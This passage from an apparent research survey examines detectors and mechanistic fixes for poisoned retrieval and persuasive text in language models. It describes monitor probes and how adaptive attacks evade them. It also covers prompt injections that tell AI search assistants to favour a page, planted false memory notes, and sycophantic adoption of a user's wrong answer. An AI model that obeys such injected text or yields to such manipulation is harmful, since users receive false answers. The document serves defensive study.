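D-SCAN, published in August 2026, trains a classifier on attention instead of applying one threshold. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, first define a document's attention density, which is the total attention that the answer gives to the document divided by the document's length. They convert the densities into shares w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one, and calculate the entropy of the shares:

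H = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ

Entropy is highest when attention is evenly spread. With five equal shares, H is ln 5, or 1.61. It is 1.38 for the first-round shares in the AV Filter example, and zero when one document gets all the attention. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when the context contained poisoned documents, an effect they call attention collapse.

D-SCAN measures entropy, variance and density for whole documents and for individual words. A linear classifier then learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each measurement. For the tests, Ren and colleagues retrieved five documents per question and, in the poisoned cases, replaced two of them with PoisonedRAG text. The questions came from three sets that require facts from several articles. The table gives AUROC:

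| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to judge the context | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| RevPRAG, as re-run by Ren and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

A small model given only the text came within about 0.03 of D-SCAN when D-SCAN used a single answer. Other models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B, whose attention Ren and colleagues analysed, scored 0.53–0.54, close to chance, so its attention contained information that was missing from its answers on this task.

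But Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned documents in D-SCAN's data had 119 to 162 words, while every clean one had exactly 100. Classifying documents by word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's. D-SCAN's lower score shows that it didn't fully use this difference, but it may have used some of it, because its density formula divides by length. Running D-SCAN again with every document cut to 100 words would show how much of its performance depends on attention.

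Even without this flaw, the results would not show how well D-SCAN works in use, because Ren and colleagues report neither a false-positive rate nor an attack success rate with the detector in place. They report that it also detects attacks that fail to change the answer, which would help an operator find planted documents but would also raise alarms about correct answers.

They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave its words higher average probabilities when the context was poisoned, and that its answers varied less when it answered ten times. A defence that uses the model's uncertainty to decide which answers to trust would therefore trust many poisoned ones. The result also seems to conflict with ZKIP's score, which assumes that removing a poisoned passage makes the model more certain.

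### RevPRAG and the activations before an answer

Attention shows where a model reads from, but not what it makes of the text. Activations contain more of that information. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, trained a classifier on the activations at the last word of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. (This is a different group from the one behind PRA-RAG.)

The classifier converts the activations from all layers into a point in a new space. Training uses three examples at a time: an anchor a, an example p of the same kind (both poisoned or both clean) and an example n of the other kind. It minimises

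L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

where d is distance and m is a fixed margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 0.5 to p and 2.0 to n give a loss of zero. If n is only 1.2 away, the loss is 0.3, and training moves the points further apart. In use, a new answer gets the label of the nearest example in a reference set, which normally holds 100 labelled examples.

Tan and colleagues used 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, half of them with poisoned text, and kept 20% for testing. Across five models with up to 13 billion parameters, RevPRAG caught 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well when all five retrieved passages were poisoned as when only one was. The AV Filter cannot do this, because the model's attention can be spread evenly across five planted passages that agree.

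These results are much better than D-SCAN's, but the test was easier. Tan and colleagues counted an example as clean only if the model had good text and gave the correct answer, and as poisoned only if it had planted text and gave the attacker's answer. This left out difficult cases, such as a wrong answer from honest documents or a correct answer despite a planted one. Ren and colleagues included failed attacks when they re-ran RevPRAG, which may be one reason it scored only 0.71–0.75.

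It is also unclear how much RevPRAG gains from reading the model's activations. With Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, it caught 97.3% of poisoned cases and flagged 1.7% of clean ones, while a classifier that read only the text caught 95.6% and flagged 1.8%. The clean passages came from Wikipedia and other web pages, but a language model wrote the PoisonedRAG passages, so either classifier could have learned to recognise machine-written prose. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts made little difference to RevPRAG, but this does not test that explanation, because the mistakes make the clean texts look even less like the poisoned ones.

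### Probes for missing or conflicting evidence

A monitor can also check whether the documents are good enough to answer from, without trying to identify an attacker. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify contexts as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. Each probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of one layer's activations at the last word of the prompt into class probabilities.

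Each of the 2,391 questions has three versions, and each version comes with five documents. The sufficient version has one document with the answer and four distractors. The insufficient version has five distractors. The conflicting version has the document with the answer, a copy of that document with a different name in place of the answer, and three distractors. Invented names replace the real ones throughout, so the models cannot answer from memory.

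Across 16 models, the probes classified 69–91% of contexts correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. A word-frequency classifier scored 36% and a natural language inference model 37%. Prompting the models to refuse or to report a conflict worked well for only a few of them:

| Model | Accuracy, best prompt | Accuracy, probe | Contexts that the probe wrongly called sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 82% | 9% |
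| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 91% | 7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 67% | 90% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 89% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% | 7% |

The last column gives the share of insufficient and conflicting contexts that the probe labelled sufficient. The best prompt matched the probe for gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the test that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Each conflicting context contains two nearly identical documents, and the other contexts don't. A program that looked for near-copies could probably find most of the conflicting contexts without detecting any disagreement, and the two text baselines might not pick up this similarity. Huq and colleagues translated the documents for 60 contexts into another language and back to change the wording, and the probes still scored 80–83%. But two near-copies put through the same translation would probably still resemble each other.

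The probes were also less accurate when the question came before the documents instead of after them. When probes trained on contexts of five documents were tested on contexts of 20, accuracy fell from 84% to 68% with Llama-3.2-3B and from 86% to 81% with Qwen3-4B. On RAGTruth, a collection of naturally occurring RAG examples, four probes reached 84–92% accuracy without further training. That test had only two classes, because RAGTruth does not label conflicts. The average F1 score, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.63–0.65, so the probes must have done poorly on the rarer class.

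Even a perfect conflict probe could not identify which document was false. If every retrieved document contained the same false claim, the probe would correctly detect no conflict.

Huq and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour using the probe results. They averaged the difference in activations between conflicting (or insufficient) contexts and sufficient ones, and added this average to the activations as a steering vector while the model answered. This made some models refuse or report a conflict more often, mostly when the vector was added in the middle or later layers. Adding it in the last layers sometimes made results worse, and it had no effect on two models that always gave an answer. The trial used 40 insufficient and 40 conflicting contexts but no sufficient ones, so it cannot show how often the vector would make a model refuse to use good documents.

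### Documents on their way into memory

Some assistants keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied documents that make an assistant store a false note, such as a preference for a certain brand, which affects later conversations. Their attack planted the note in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5. Stricter instructions helped some models a great deal, but on Kimi-K2.6 the attack's success rate against one such defence rose from 6% to 65% once the attacker adapted to it.

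A monitor could check each document before the assistant writes anything to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on activations averaged over each document to separate clean documents from those that carried the attack. The best single-layer probes had AUROCs of 0.93–0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. AUROC does not measure how many harmless documents such a probe would block at a useful threshold. The attack reuses one template for many false notes, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

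Without adjustment, a probe trained on one model performed at chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.48–0.54. After the researchers rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, the AUROC rose to 0.74–0.85, close to the 0.77–0.88 of probes trained directly on the second model. A vendor that replaces its model would therefore need to realign its probes or train new ones.

Attention was a less reliable sign. Every vulnerable model attended more to successful attacks than to failed ones. But gpt-oss-20b also attended noticeably to the planted text without ever storing the false note, so a monitor that relied on attention could flag an attack that had failed.

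### New attacks, informed attackers and honest surprises

RevPRAG tested its classifier on three ways of writing poisoned text and caught 96–99% of the resulting answers with each. It reports no test on a type of attack that was missing from the training data. For new attacks, it proposes collecting examples and retraining, which protects users only after somebody has noticed the attack.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes for hidden instructions partly track how far a conversation has progressed and how much text the model has just read. They can therefore pass a standard test but raise false alarms on harmless text. Adding clean runs of the same tasks and harmless look-alikes to the training data removed most of the problem in applications the probes were trained on. In new applications, the added data still reduced false alarms,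 but detection varied with the model and the choice of threshold.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can weaken it considerably. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe for hidden instructions on one layer of Qwen3-4B. Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a classifier that read the text. At a threshold that blocked 5% of clean inputs, the probe caught all ordinary attacks but only 48% of those designed to evade it. The text classifier caught 63% of the ordinary attacks and 60% of the evasive ones, so the evasion was specific to the probe. This is a good reason to use both, although an attacker could design documents to evade both.

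Choudhary and colleagues attacked their own AV Filter with full access to the model and to the other retrieved passages. The attacks succeeded on 10–35% of questions, averaging 22%. Each test had only 20 questions, mostly chosen because an ordinary attack had already worked on them. Preparing one passage took about two to five hours of computing, which would deter an attacker with thousands of targets but not someone targeting a single valuable question. The later *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports that its attack kept a high success rate against the filter with two planted documents in ten.

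Planting more passages also weakens the filter, even when they aren't specially designed to evade it. With four poisoned passages in ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33% of multiple-choice questions despite the filter. Dahal and Xiong found a more severe version of this problem in two detectors that look for a contrast among the retrieved documents. The detectors' AUROC fell from 0.999 with one poisoned document to 0.46 with five, slightly worse than guessing.

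Accurate documents that contradict the model's memory are a harder problem, because they may have the same effect inside the model as false ones. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared a model's activations just before true and false completions, and called the difference a truth vector. They measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without a supporting document in the context. Documents that contradicted the model's memory turned the vector further than documents that agreed with it.

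They did not test a detector, but the result suggests that a probe trained to recognise contradiction would flag an accurate report of a new chief executive as well as a forged one. The AV Filter has a similar weakness, since the only page with the new name may receive most of the model's attention. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can remove correct passages when few of them contain the answer. None of the papers on the AV Filter, D-SCAN and RevPRAG gives a separate false-positive rate for true but surprising documents. A test could pair genuine updates with false ones of the same style and length, much as the study of injection probes used harmless look-alikes.

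### Access, cost and what happens after a flag

Companies that rent a model normally can't see its attention or activations, but the provider could run the monitor for them. Another option is to monitor a different model whose attention is visible. Choudhary and colleagues obtained the GPT-4o results above by running the same passages through Mistral-7B and using its attention. This works if passages that have an unusual effect on Mistral-7B also have one on GPT-4o, and it could miss text that affects only GPT-4o.

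| Monitor | What it reads | Extra work per question | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV Filter | Attention, from the model or a stand-in | About two more answers if it removes one passage | A shorter list of passages |
| D-SCAN | Attention | None with one answer, nine more answers for its best results | A flag |
| RevPRAG | Activations at all layers | About 0.002 seconds | A flag on the answer |
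| Huq and colleagues' probes | Activations at one layer | One small calculation | Sufficient, insufficient or conflicting |

Most of these monitors add little time compared with the text-based checker in *Trustworthy RAG*, which added about 14.7 seconds per case. The AV Filter is the exception, because in its published algorithm the model answers three times. It answers first so that the filter can sort the passages by attention (models tend to favour the most recent text), again so that the filter can score them, and finally from the passages that remain.

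False alarms may be a bigger drawback of these monitors than the computation they require. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions and retrieves poisoned text for ten of them. A monitor that catches 98% of attacks and flags 1% of clean answers, roughly RevPRAG's published performance, would raise about 110 alarms, of which only about ten would be real. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns that its own detector would also raise more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare, unless its false-positive rate is extremely low.

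The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Withholding every flagged answer would deny 100 users a good answer in this example. It would also give attackers a new way to make the system refuse, by planting text that sets off the monitor. Answering from the model's memory avoids a refusal but loses whatever the documents could have added. A slower second check on the 110 flagged answers would be practical even if checking all 10,000 were not.

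RevPRAG doesn't identify the document responsible, so an operator who wants to remove it needs a separate tracing method. The AV Filter removes the suspect passage and can pass the remaining passages to another defence. When Choudhary and colleagues applied RobustRAG's keyword rule after the filter, attack success averaged 1.2%, lower than with either defence alone. But with Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, the combination's accuracy under attack was 58%, compared with 73–79% for the AV Filter alone.

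The probes of Huq and colleagues allow a more specific response. If the evidence is insufficient, the system can search again, and if it conflicts, the system can show the user both claims and their sources. A false alarm about a memory write does less damage than one about an answer, because the assistant can still reply and save the note only after the user confirms it.

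## Tracing how persuasive text flips an answer, and editing the heads responsible

A monitor raises a flag but doesn't change the model. If researchers could find the components through which a misleading passage changes the answer, they might be able to edit them so that the model still answers correctly after reading the passage. The most detailed attempt is *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, first released in May 2026), which studied four small open models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

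The main test has 489 factual questions with four options each. Every question comes with nine short passages that argue for a wrong option, three each by appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. For example, the right answer to one question is Ferdinand Magellan, and a passage argues for Christopher Columbus by praising his skill as a navigator. The models were instructed to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user. Even so, adding a passage produced a wrong answer in 34% (Gemma-3) to 63% (OLMo-2) of cases where the model had answered correctly without one.

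Those passages appear as the user's own argument, but a second test is closer to retrieval-augmented generation. The model chooses the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page contains an added instruction telling AI search assistants to choose it. Sun and colleagues use this indirect prompt injection to imitate generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI search engines favour them. The instruction changed the model's choice on 31–59% of 998 queries.

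### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, Sun and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run the model on the question without the passage and save the output of every component.
2. Run it with the passage, so that it gives the wrong answer.
3. Run it with the passage again, but replace one component's output with the saved version. The rest of the model computes as usual.
4. Record how far the probability of the correct option rises, and average this over many examples.

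Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 90% without the passage and 10% with it. If copying one attention head's saved output raises the figure to 55%, that head accounts for 45 of the 80 lost points. If copying another head's output leaves it at 10%, that head has little to do with the change. (These numbers are invented.)

Sun and colleagues tried every head in each model, using only examples in which the passage had moved the model from a clear preference for the right option to a clear preference for the wrong one. Llama-3 has 1,024 heads, and a single one, head 24 in layer 17, had about four times the effect of the next. The table shows the gain in the correct option's probability, in percentage points:

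| Model | Head | Whole output restored | Attention alone restored | Next-strongest head, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 12.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 21.9 |

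Sun and colleagues call these the decision heads. The effect is less concentrated in Qwen3, where restoring both heads together recovered about 80 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. In the web-page test, the Llama-3 head again had the largest effect, a gain of 32 points, but in Gemma-3 a different head had a slightly larger effect than the decision head.

### From the passage to the wrong option

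According to Sun and colleagues, the passage changes the answer in three steps. Heads in earlier layers read the passage and alter the activations of the answer options, raising a single number, the routing feature, for the option that the passage supports. The decision heads attend to the option with the highest number, then copy its identity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

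The evidence is strongest for the last step. A decision head's outputs form four clusters, one per option, arranged roughly like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the right option's cluster to the wrong option's. Because the pyramid spans only three dimensions, Sun and colleagues restored just those three in Llama-3's decision head. This recovered 50 points, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none.

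An attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and passes on information from them. The passage could have interfered with either step, so Sun and colleagues restored only the attention weights. In Llama-3, this raised the correct option's probability by 42.10 points, compared with 47.28 when they restored the head's whole output. The attention weights therefore accounted for about 89% of the head's effect. For the other four heads, the share was 70–87%.

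What directs the attention? A head scores each earlier word by comparing a query, computed from the last word of the prompt, with a key, computed from the earlier word. Sun and colleagues found that a much simpler formula comes close to these scores:

score(j) ≈ c · (u_q · h_last) · (u_k · h_j)

Here h_j is the activation at word j, h_last is the activation at the last word, u_q and u_k are two fixed directions, and c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on u_k · h_j, the routing feature. The decision heads mostly read it from the line break that ends each option.

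To test whether the feature causes the choice, Sun and colleagues removed it everywhere and then added a large amount to one option. They did this for each of the four options in turn, so an edit with no effect would succeed 25% of the time. Llama-3 chose the selected option 56% of the time, Gemma-3 76%, OLMo-2 88% and Qwen3 90%. Adding a random direction instead left the rate at about 25%. The feature clearly influences the choice, but in Llama-3 even a large addition failed almost half the time, so other parts of the model must also affect the choice.

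The first step, in which early heads read the passage, has the weakest support. Sun and colleagues replaced the promoted name in each passage with a phrase such as "a person" and kept the altered passages that no longer misled the model. They then chose eight early heads in each model and copied those heads' outputs from the run with the original passage into the run with the altered one. This moved the answer 72% of the way towards the persuaded result in Llama-3 and 66% in OLMo-2, but only 32% in Qwen3 and 12% in Gemma-3. Copying in the opposite direction undid 26–63% of the persuasion.

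The paper's term for what these heads attend to, "persuasive keywords", is also slightly oversimplified. At the words of the promoted option, the selected heads gave about 40% of their attention to the passage. Within the passage, names received far more attention than their share of the text would predict, but more than half of the attention went to ordinary words.

The heads do more than match a repeated name. When Sun and colleagues replaced each name with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, persuasion succeeded 13–27 percentage points less often. It still succeeded in 21–39% of cases, and the same decision heads had the largest effect.

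### The same heads respond to good evidence

The most important result for a defence may come from a test unrelated to persuasion. Sun and colleagues used the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which each question comes with a short text that leaves the answer open and a longer version that adds the missing fact. The correct option for the short text is that the answer cannot be determined, and the model should change its answer when given the longer version.

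Copying the decision head's output from the longer version into the shorter one produced the supported answer in 45% of cases in Llama-3 and 47% in Gemma-3, the highest rate for any head in each model. OLMo-2's decision head ranked second, with 40%. Qwen3's two heads ranked first and third, but changed few decisions on their own (6% and 1%).

The decision heads therefore seem to choose options based on the context, whether or not it is misleading. Switching them off would probably make a model harder to mislead but worse at using documents. A monitor that flagged every switch in their output to a different option would also flag justified changes of answer.

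Sun and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the right option from the one the persuasive text promoted, using activations just before the decision heads. The probes were 81–90% accurate on new questions. But persuasion had succeeded in every example, so the probes may just have recognised the option the model was about to choose.

### A small correction to the keys

Instead of removing the decision heads, Sun and colleagues changed how they compute keys. A head normally multiplies the activation h at each word by a matrix of weights, W_K, to get the key W_K h. The corrected head uses

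W_K h + B(Aᵀh)

where A and B are two small learned matrices. Aᵀh extracts two numbers from the activation, and B turns them into an adjustment to the key. The correction is called rank-2 because everything it does passes through those two numbers. It changes how much attention each word attracts from the decision heads and leaves the model's original weights alone. This makes it much narrower than a steering vector that shifts a model's trust in its whole context.

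For the factual questions, training rewarded the correct answer when a persuasive passage was present, moved attention from the promoted option to the correct one, and penalised changes to the model's answers without a passage. For the web pages, training discouraged the model from choosing the page with the instruction. Each model had a separate correction for each task, tested on questions that were not in the training data.

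| Model | Accuracy under persuasion | Same, with the correction's sign reversed | Clean answers kept | Promoted page chosen | Clean page choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.7% → 75.1% | 22.2% | 95.2% | 83.7% → 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.6% → 79.9% | 36.6% | 95.7% | 51.6% → 22.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.8% → 90.1% | 7.1% | 96.4% | 47.1% → 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4% → 75.1% | 14.8% | 95.2% | 51.6% → 19.6% | 79.1% |

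Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12.30 to 41.27 points, and the models kept 95–96% of their clean answers. The test sets were small, and the percentages are consistent with 28 to 47 questions per set. If so, each correction changed only one or two clean answers, and the true loss could be several points higher or lower.

In the web-page task, the correction cut the promoted page's selection rate by 28.75 to 47.06 percentage points, but with much larger side effects. When no page contained an injected instruction, the corrected models chose a different page on 18–32% of queries. Sun and colleagues measured this against each model's choice before the correction, so some of the new choices may have been just as good. A search company would still hesitate to change that many of its ordinary results.

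OLMo-2's rate of 2% also looks too low. If the promoted page was as likely as the other three to be the best one, a perfect judge would still choose it about a quarter of the time. The training objective discouraged the model from choosing the promoted page even when it would have chosen that page without the instruction.

### What the controls show

Almost any extra training might make a model slightly more resistant, so Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on randomly chosen heads. This changed accuracy under persuasion by less than one point, and random corrections of matching size in the decision heads did no better. On the web-page task, the random-head correction lowered OLMo-2's selection of the promoted page by seven points, compared with 45 for the correction trained on the decision heads, and made almost no difference in the other three models. The benefit therefore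 depends on both the choice of heads and the learned direction.

Reversing the sign of the correction lowered accuracy under persuasion by 31–42 points, and OLMo-2 and Qwen3 then scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that the correction acts on the same pathway as persuasion. It also means anyone who controls a model's weights could make the model much easier to mislead by changing one or two heads. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism could help attackers as well as defenders.

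The correction also worked on types of appeal that were missing from its training. When Sun and colleagues trained it on two of the three types, accuracy on the third rose by 8.5–45.2 points, usually about as much as on the two used in training. The clearest exception came when they left emotional appeals out of training for Llama-3: accuracy rose by 17 points on emotional appeals and 27 on the others.

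All the persuasion questions in these tests were ones that the model answered correctly without a passage, so a model that ignored every passage would score 100% and keep all its clean answers. The results therefore don't show whether the corrected models resist bad arguments or ignore all arguments. Running them on the benchmark with the missing facts would help to determine which.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) offers a benchmark that tests whether a model resists unsupported pressure from a user and whether it changes its answer when given relevant contextual information. The paper calls a failure to update contextual stubbornness. Its method reduces attention to the words that apply pressure and increases attention to the contextual information. Across five models, those using the method gave in to pressure 18.8 points less often than with the strongest alternative,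 and updated 5.5 points more often when incorrect claims and conflicting information appeared together. The method assumes that the contextual information is sound, so in a RAG system with a poisoned corpus it might amplify the planted passage.

### Replications, and where the circuit changes

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar division of labour among heads. They used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They also made a version with no user opinion, in which they changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two options. Heads that mattered in both cases were finding the answer, and those that mattered only when the user gave an opinion were carrying that opinion.

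In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the end of the prompt around layer 12, and the model began to retrieve its answer at layer 17, the same layer as Sun and colleagues' decision head in Llama-3. On a sample of questions where the model had adopted the user's wrong answer, restoring four early heads cut the rate of adopting it from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

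Chen and colleagues also tested trivia questions that the model answered in its own words. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as for multiple choice, although the measurement covered only the first word or part of a word of each answer. Eight of the ten also matched when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four matched when the user asked "Are you sure?", and some of the new heads appeared to suppress the original answer. A correction trained on one form of pressure could therefore fail against another.

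The early heads may be better to edit than the decision heads because they act before the model retrieves its answer. Switching off just one in Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most six. But a user's correct opinion probably passes through the same heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found a small group of middle-layer heads that attend to a user's disagreement, and steering them made the model abandon correct answers less often.

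Experiments on knowledge conflicts give another reason to be cautious about editing individual heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) describes an earlier method, PH3, that disabled selected late-layer heads to change whether a model relied on its memory or its context. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, so editing one head may push the model in the wrong direction.

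The benefit of editing a few heads may also depend on model size. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) examined a related effect, in which a model's answer to one question changes its answer to the next, in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The ten strongest heads carried the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28–40% of it in the two largest. If persuasion follows the same pattern, correcting one or two heads would achieve less in a large commercial model than in the models of 4 to 12 billion parameters that Sun and colleagues tested.

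Armstrong also found that changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, could reverse the heads' effect. This happened in one of the six models tested, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, when it was told to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. Sun and colleagues used the same model, and reversing their correction lowered its accuracy by 38 points. The decision heads may not behave like the heads in Armstrong's experiment, but anyone who installs such a correction would need to retest it after changing the system prompt or the model.

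The test conditions are still far from those of an ordinary RAG system. Sun and colleagues' correction acts on a printed list of four options, which a user asking who runs OpenAI would not provide. Chen and colleagues' trivia test suggests that the early part of the pathway still works without such a list, but they did not test the correction. The passages also came from existing material, not from an attacker who knew about the correction. In the test with descriptions instead of names, Llama-3's decision head accounted for 67% of the probability that the correct option had lost, so roughly a third of the effect may have travelled by other routes, which such an attacker could try to exploit.

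## Steering a model between its memory and its context

The correction to the persuasion heads changes how one or two attention heads choose among printed options. A steering vector has a broader effect because it shifts how much the model relies on its context for any question, so it could protect an ordinary RAG system against a planted fact. It could also make the system ignore a correct document.

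### Finding and applying the direction

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, released in October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues compare a model's activations on the same questions with and without a false passage. Their main test set, NQ-Swap, takes passages for Natural Questions and replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. One passage gives the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* 775 episodes. The method has five steps:

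1. Run the model on each question alone (the clean prompt) and on the false passage followed by the question (the conflict prompt). Keep the questions that the model answers correctly alone but wrongly after the passage.
2. Record the activation at the last word of each prompt, at every layer, and average each kind over all the questions.
3. Choose the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions. This was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 16 in Gemma-2-9B.
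4. Subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector: v = h̄(clean) − h̄(conflict).
5. For a new question, add a multiple of v to the activation h at the last word of the prompt, in that layer only: h′ = h + αv.

A positive α moves the activation towards its usual state when there is no passage, so the model relies more on memory. A negative α makes the model rely more on the context, and an α of zero has no effect.

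Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the clean average is (2, 1) and the conflict average is (0, 3), then v is (2, −2). Suppose a new prompt with a passage has the activation (0.5, 2.5). Setting α to 0.5 gives (1.5, 1.5), which is closer to the clean average, and setting it to −0.5 gives (−0.5, 3.5), which is further away.

The earlier *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) instead compared paired prompts that contained the same passage and question and differed only in the instruction. One instruction was to follow the context, and the other was to follow prior knowledge.

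### How far steering moves the answer

The table shows how often each model answered from memory on NQ-Swap with Lou and colleagues' vector and with two other methods they ran for comparison, SpARE and JuICE.

| Model | No steering | Steering vector | SpARE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
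| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 55.4% | 57.1% |

A model that ignored every passage would score 100%, as in the persuasion tests. Vectors from randomly split prompts made almost no difference, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

Steering still helped when more passages supported the false answer. With eight such passages, Llama gave the memory answer on 17.1% of questions without steering and 47.9% with it, a gain of 31 points, compared with 23 for a single passage.

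Steering did not change some answers. Given a passage that placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, the model still answered "Africa" even at α = 3. On other questions, steering produced an answer that contained both claims, or a third answer that was also wrong.

The vector from NQ-Swap also worked unevenly on other test sets. With Llama, it raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, which uses coherent false paragraphs, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, a set of altered facts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found similar variation when steering code-writing models, whose memory of a software library may conflict with a document.

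Strong steering can also ruin the output. On MacNoise, another set of altered passages, Llama produced 1,047 valid outputs without steering, 749 at the selected strength and 159 at the highest strength listed. The rate of memory answers rose from 46.7% without steering to 72.4% at the selected strength. If these are percentages of the valid outputs, their number rose only from about 489 to 542. On CounterFact, by the same calculation, the number of memory answers fell from about 780 to 753.

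Steering towards memory also lowers accuracy when no passage contradicts the model, so adding the vector does not have the same effect as removing the passage. On questions that Llama had answered correctly every time, steering lowered accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the test set.

### Editing selected features

A steering vector changes everything its direction represents. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) tried to make a narrower edit with a method called SpARE. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature represents a single thing.

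SpARE first collects prompts in which the context contradicts the model's memory, and sorts them by which source the model followed. It then picks the features whose values best predict which source that was. Some features have higher values when the model follows the context, and others when it follows memory.

To steer towards memory, SpARE lowers the context features and raises the memory features. It subtracts no more from a context feature than that feature's average value when the model follows the context, and it raises a memory feature only up to its average value when the model follows memory. If a context feature has a value of 3 and an average of 2, SpARE subtracts 2. If a memory feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4, SpARE adds 3. It then converts these changes into an adjustment to the activation. To steer towards the context, it lowers the memory features and raises the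 context features in the same way.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues edited fewer than 0.05% of the features in six Gemma-2-9B layers. However, their method needs a suitable autoencoder for every layer it edits, while Lou and colleagues' vector needs only averages and did better on three of the four models in the table.

Even SpARE may change more features than it needs to. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that changing one well-chosen feature sometimes worked better than changing the whole set. Their method, KPI, raises each feature's activation in turn and records which other features rise with it. It selects features that many others activate, then keeps those in the layer with the strongest effect and in the layers before it. For Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features.

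KPI steers the model towards the context. Its tests used questions where the model had kept its own answer despite an altered passage, and steering succeeded if the model switched to the altered answer. On NQ-Swap with Gemma-2-9B, KPI succeeded on 79.3% of questions and SpARE on 69.5%, compared with 0.7% without steering. Where there was no conflict, KPI kept 99.2% of answers correct and SpARE kept 76.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, KPI's lead over SpARE on NQ-Swap was much smaller (50.7% against 48.8%).

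### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, measured the role swapping that limits head-disabling methods such as PH3. They ranked the leading "context heads" in Gemma-2B by their effect on questions about capital cities when the false text was a single sentence, then tested the same heads with a coherent false paragraph. The effect reversed for two of the top four heads, and for one of these the change in the probability of the context's answer went from +13 percentage points to −17.

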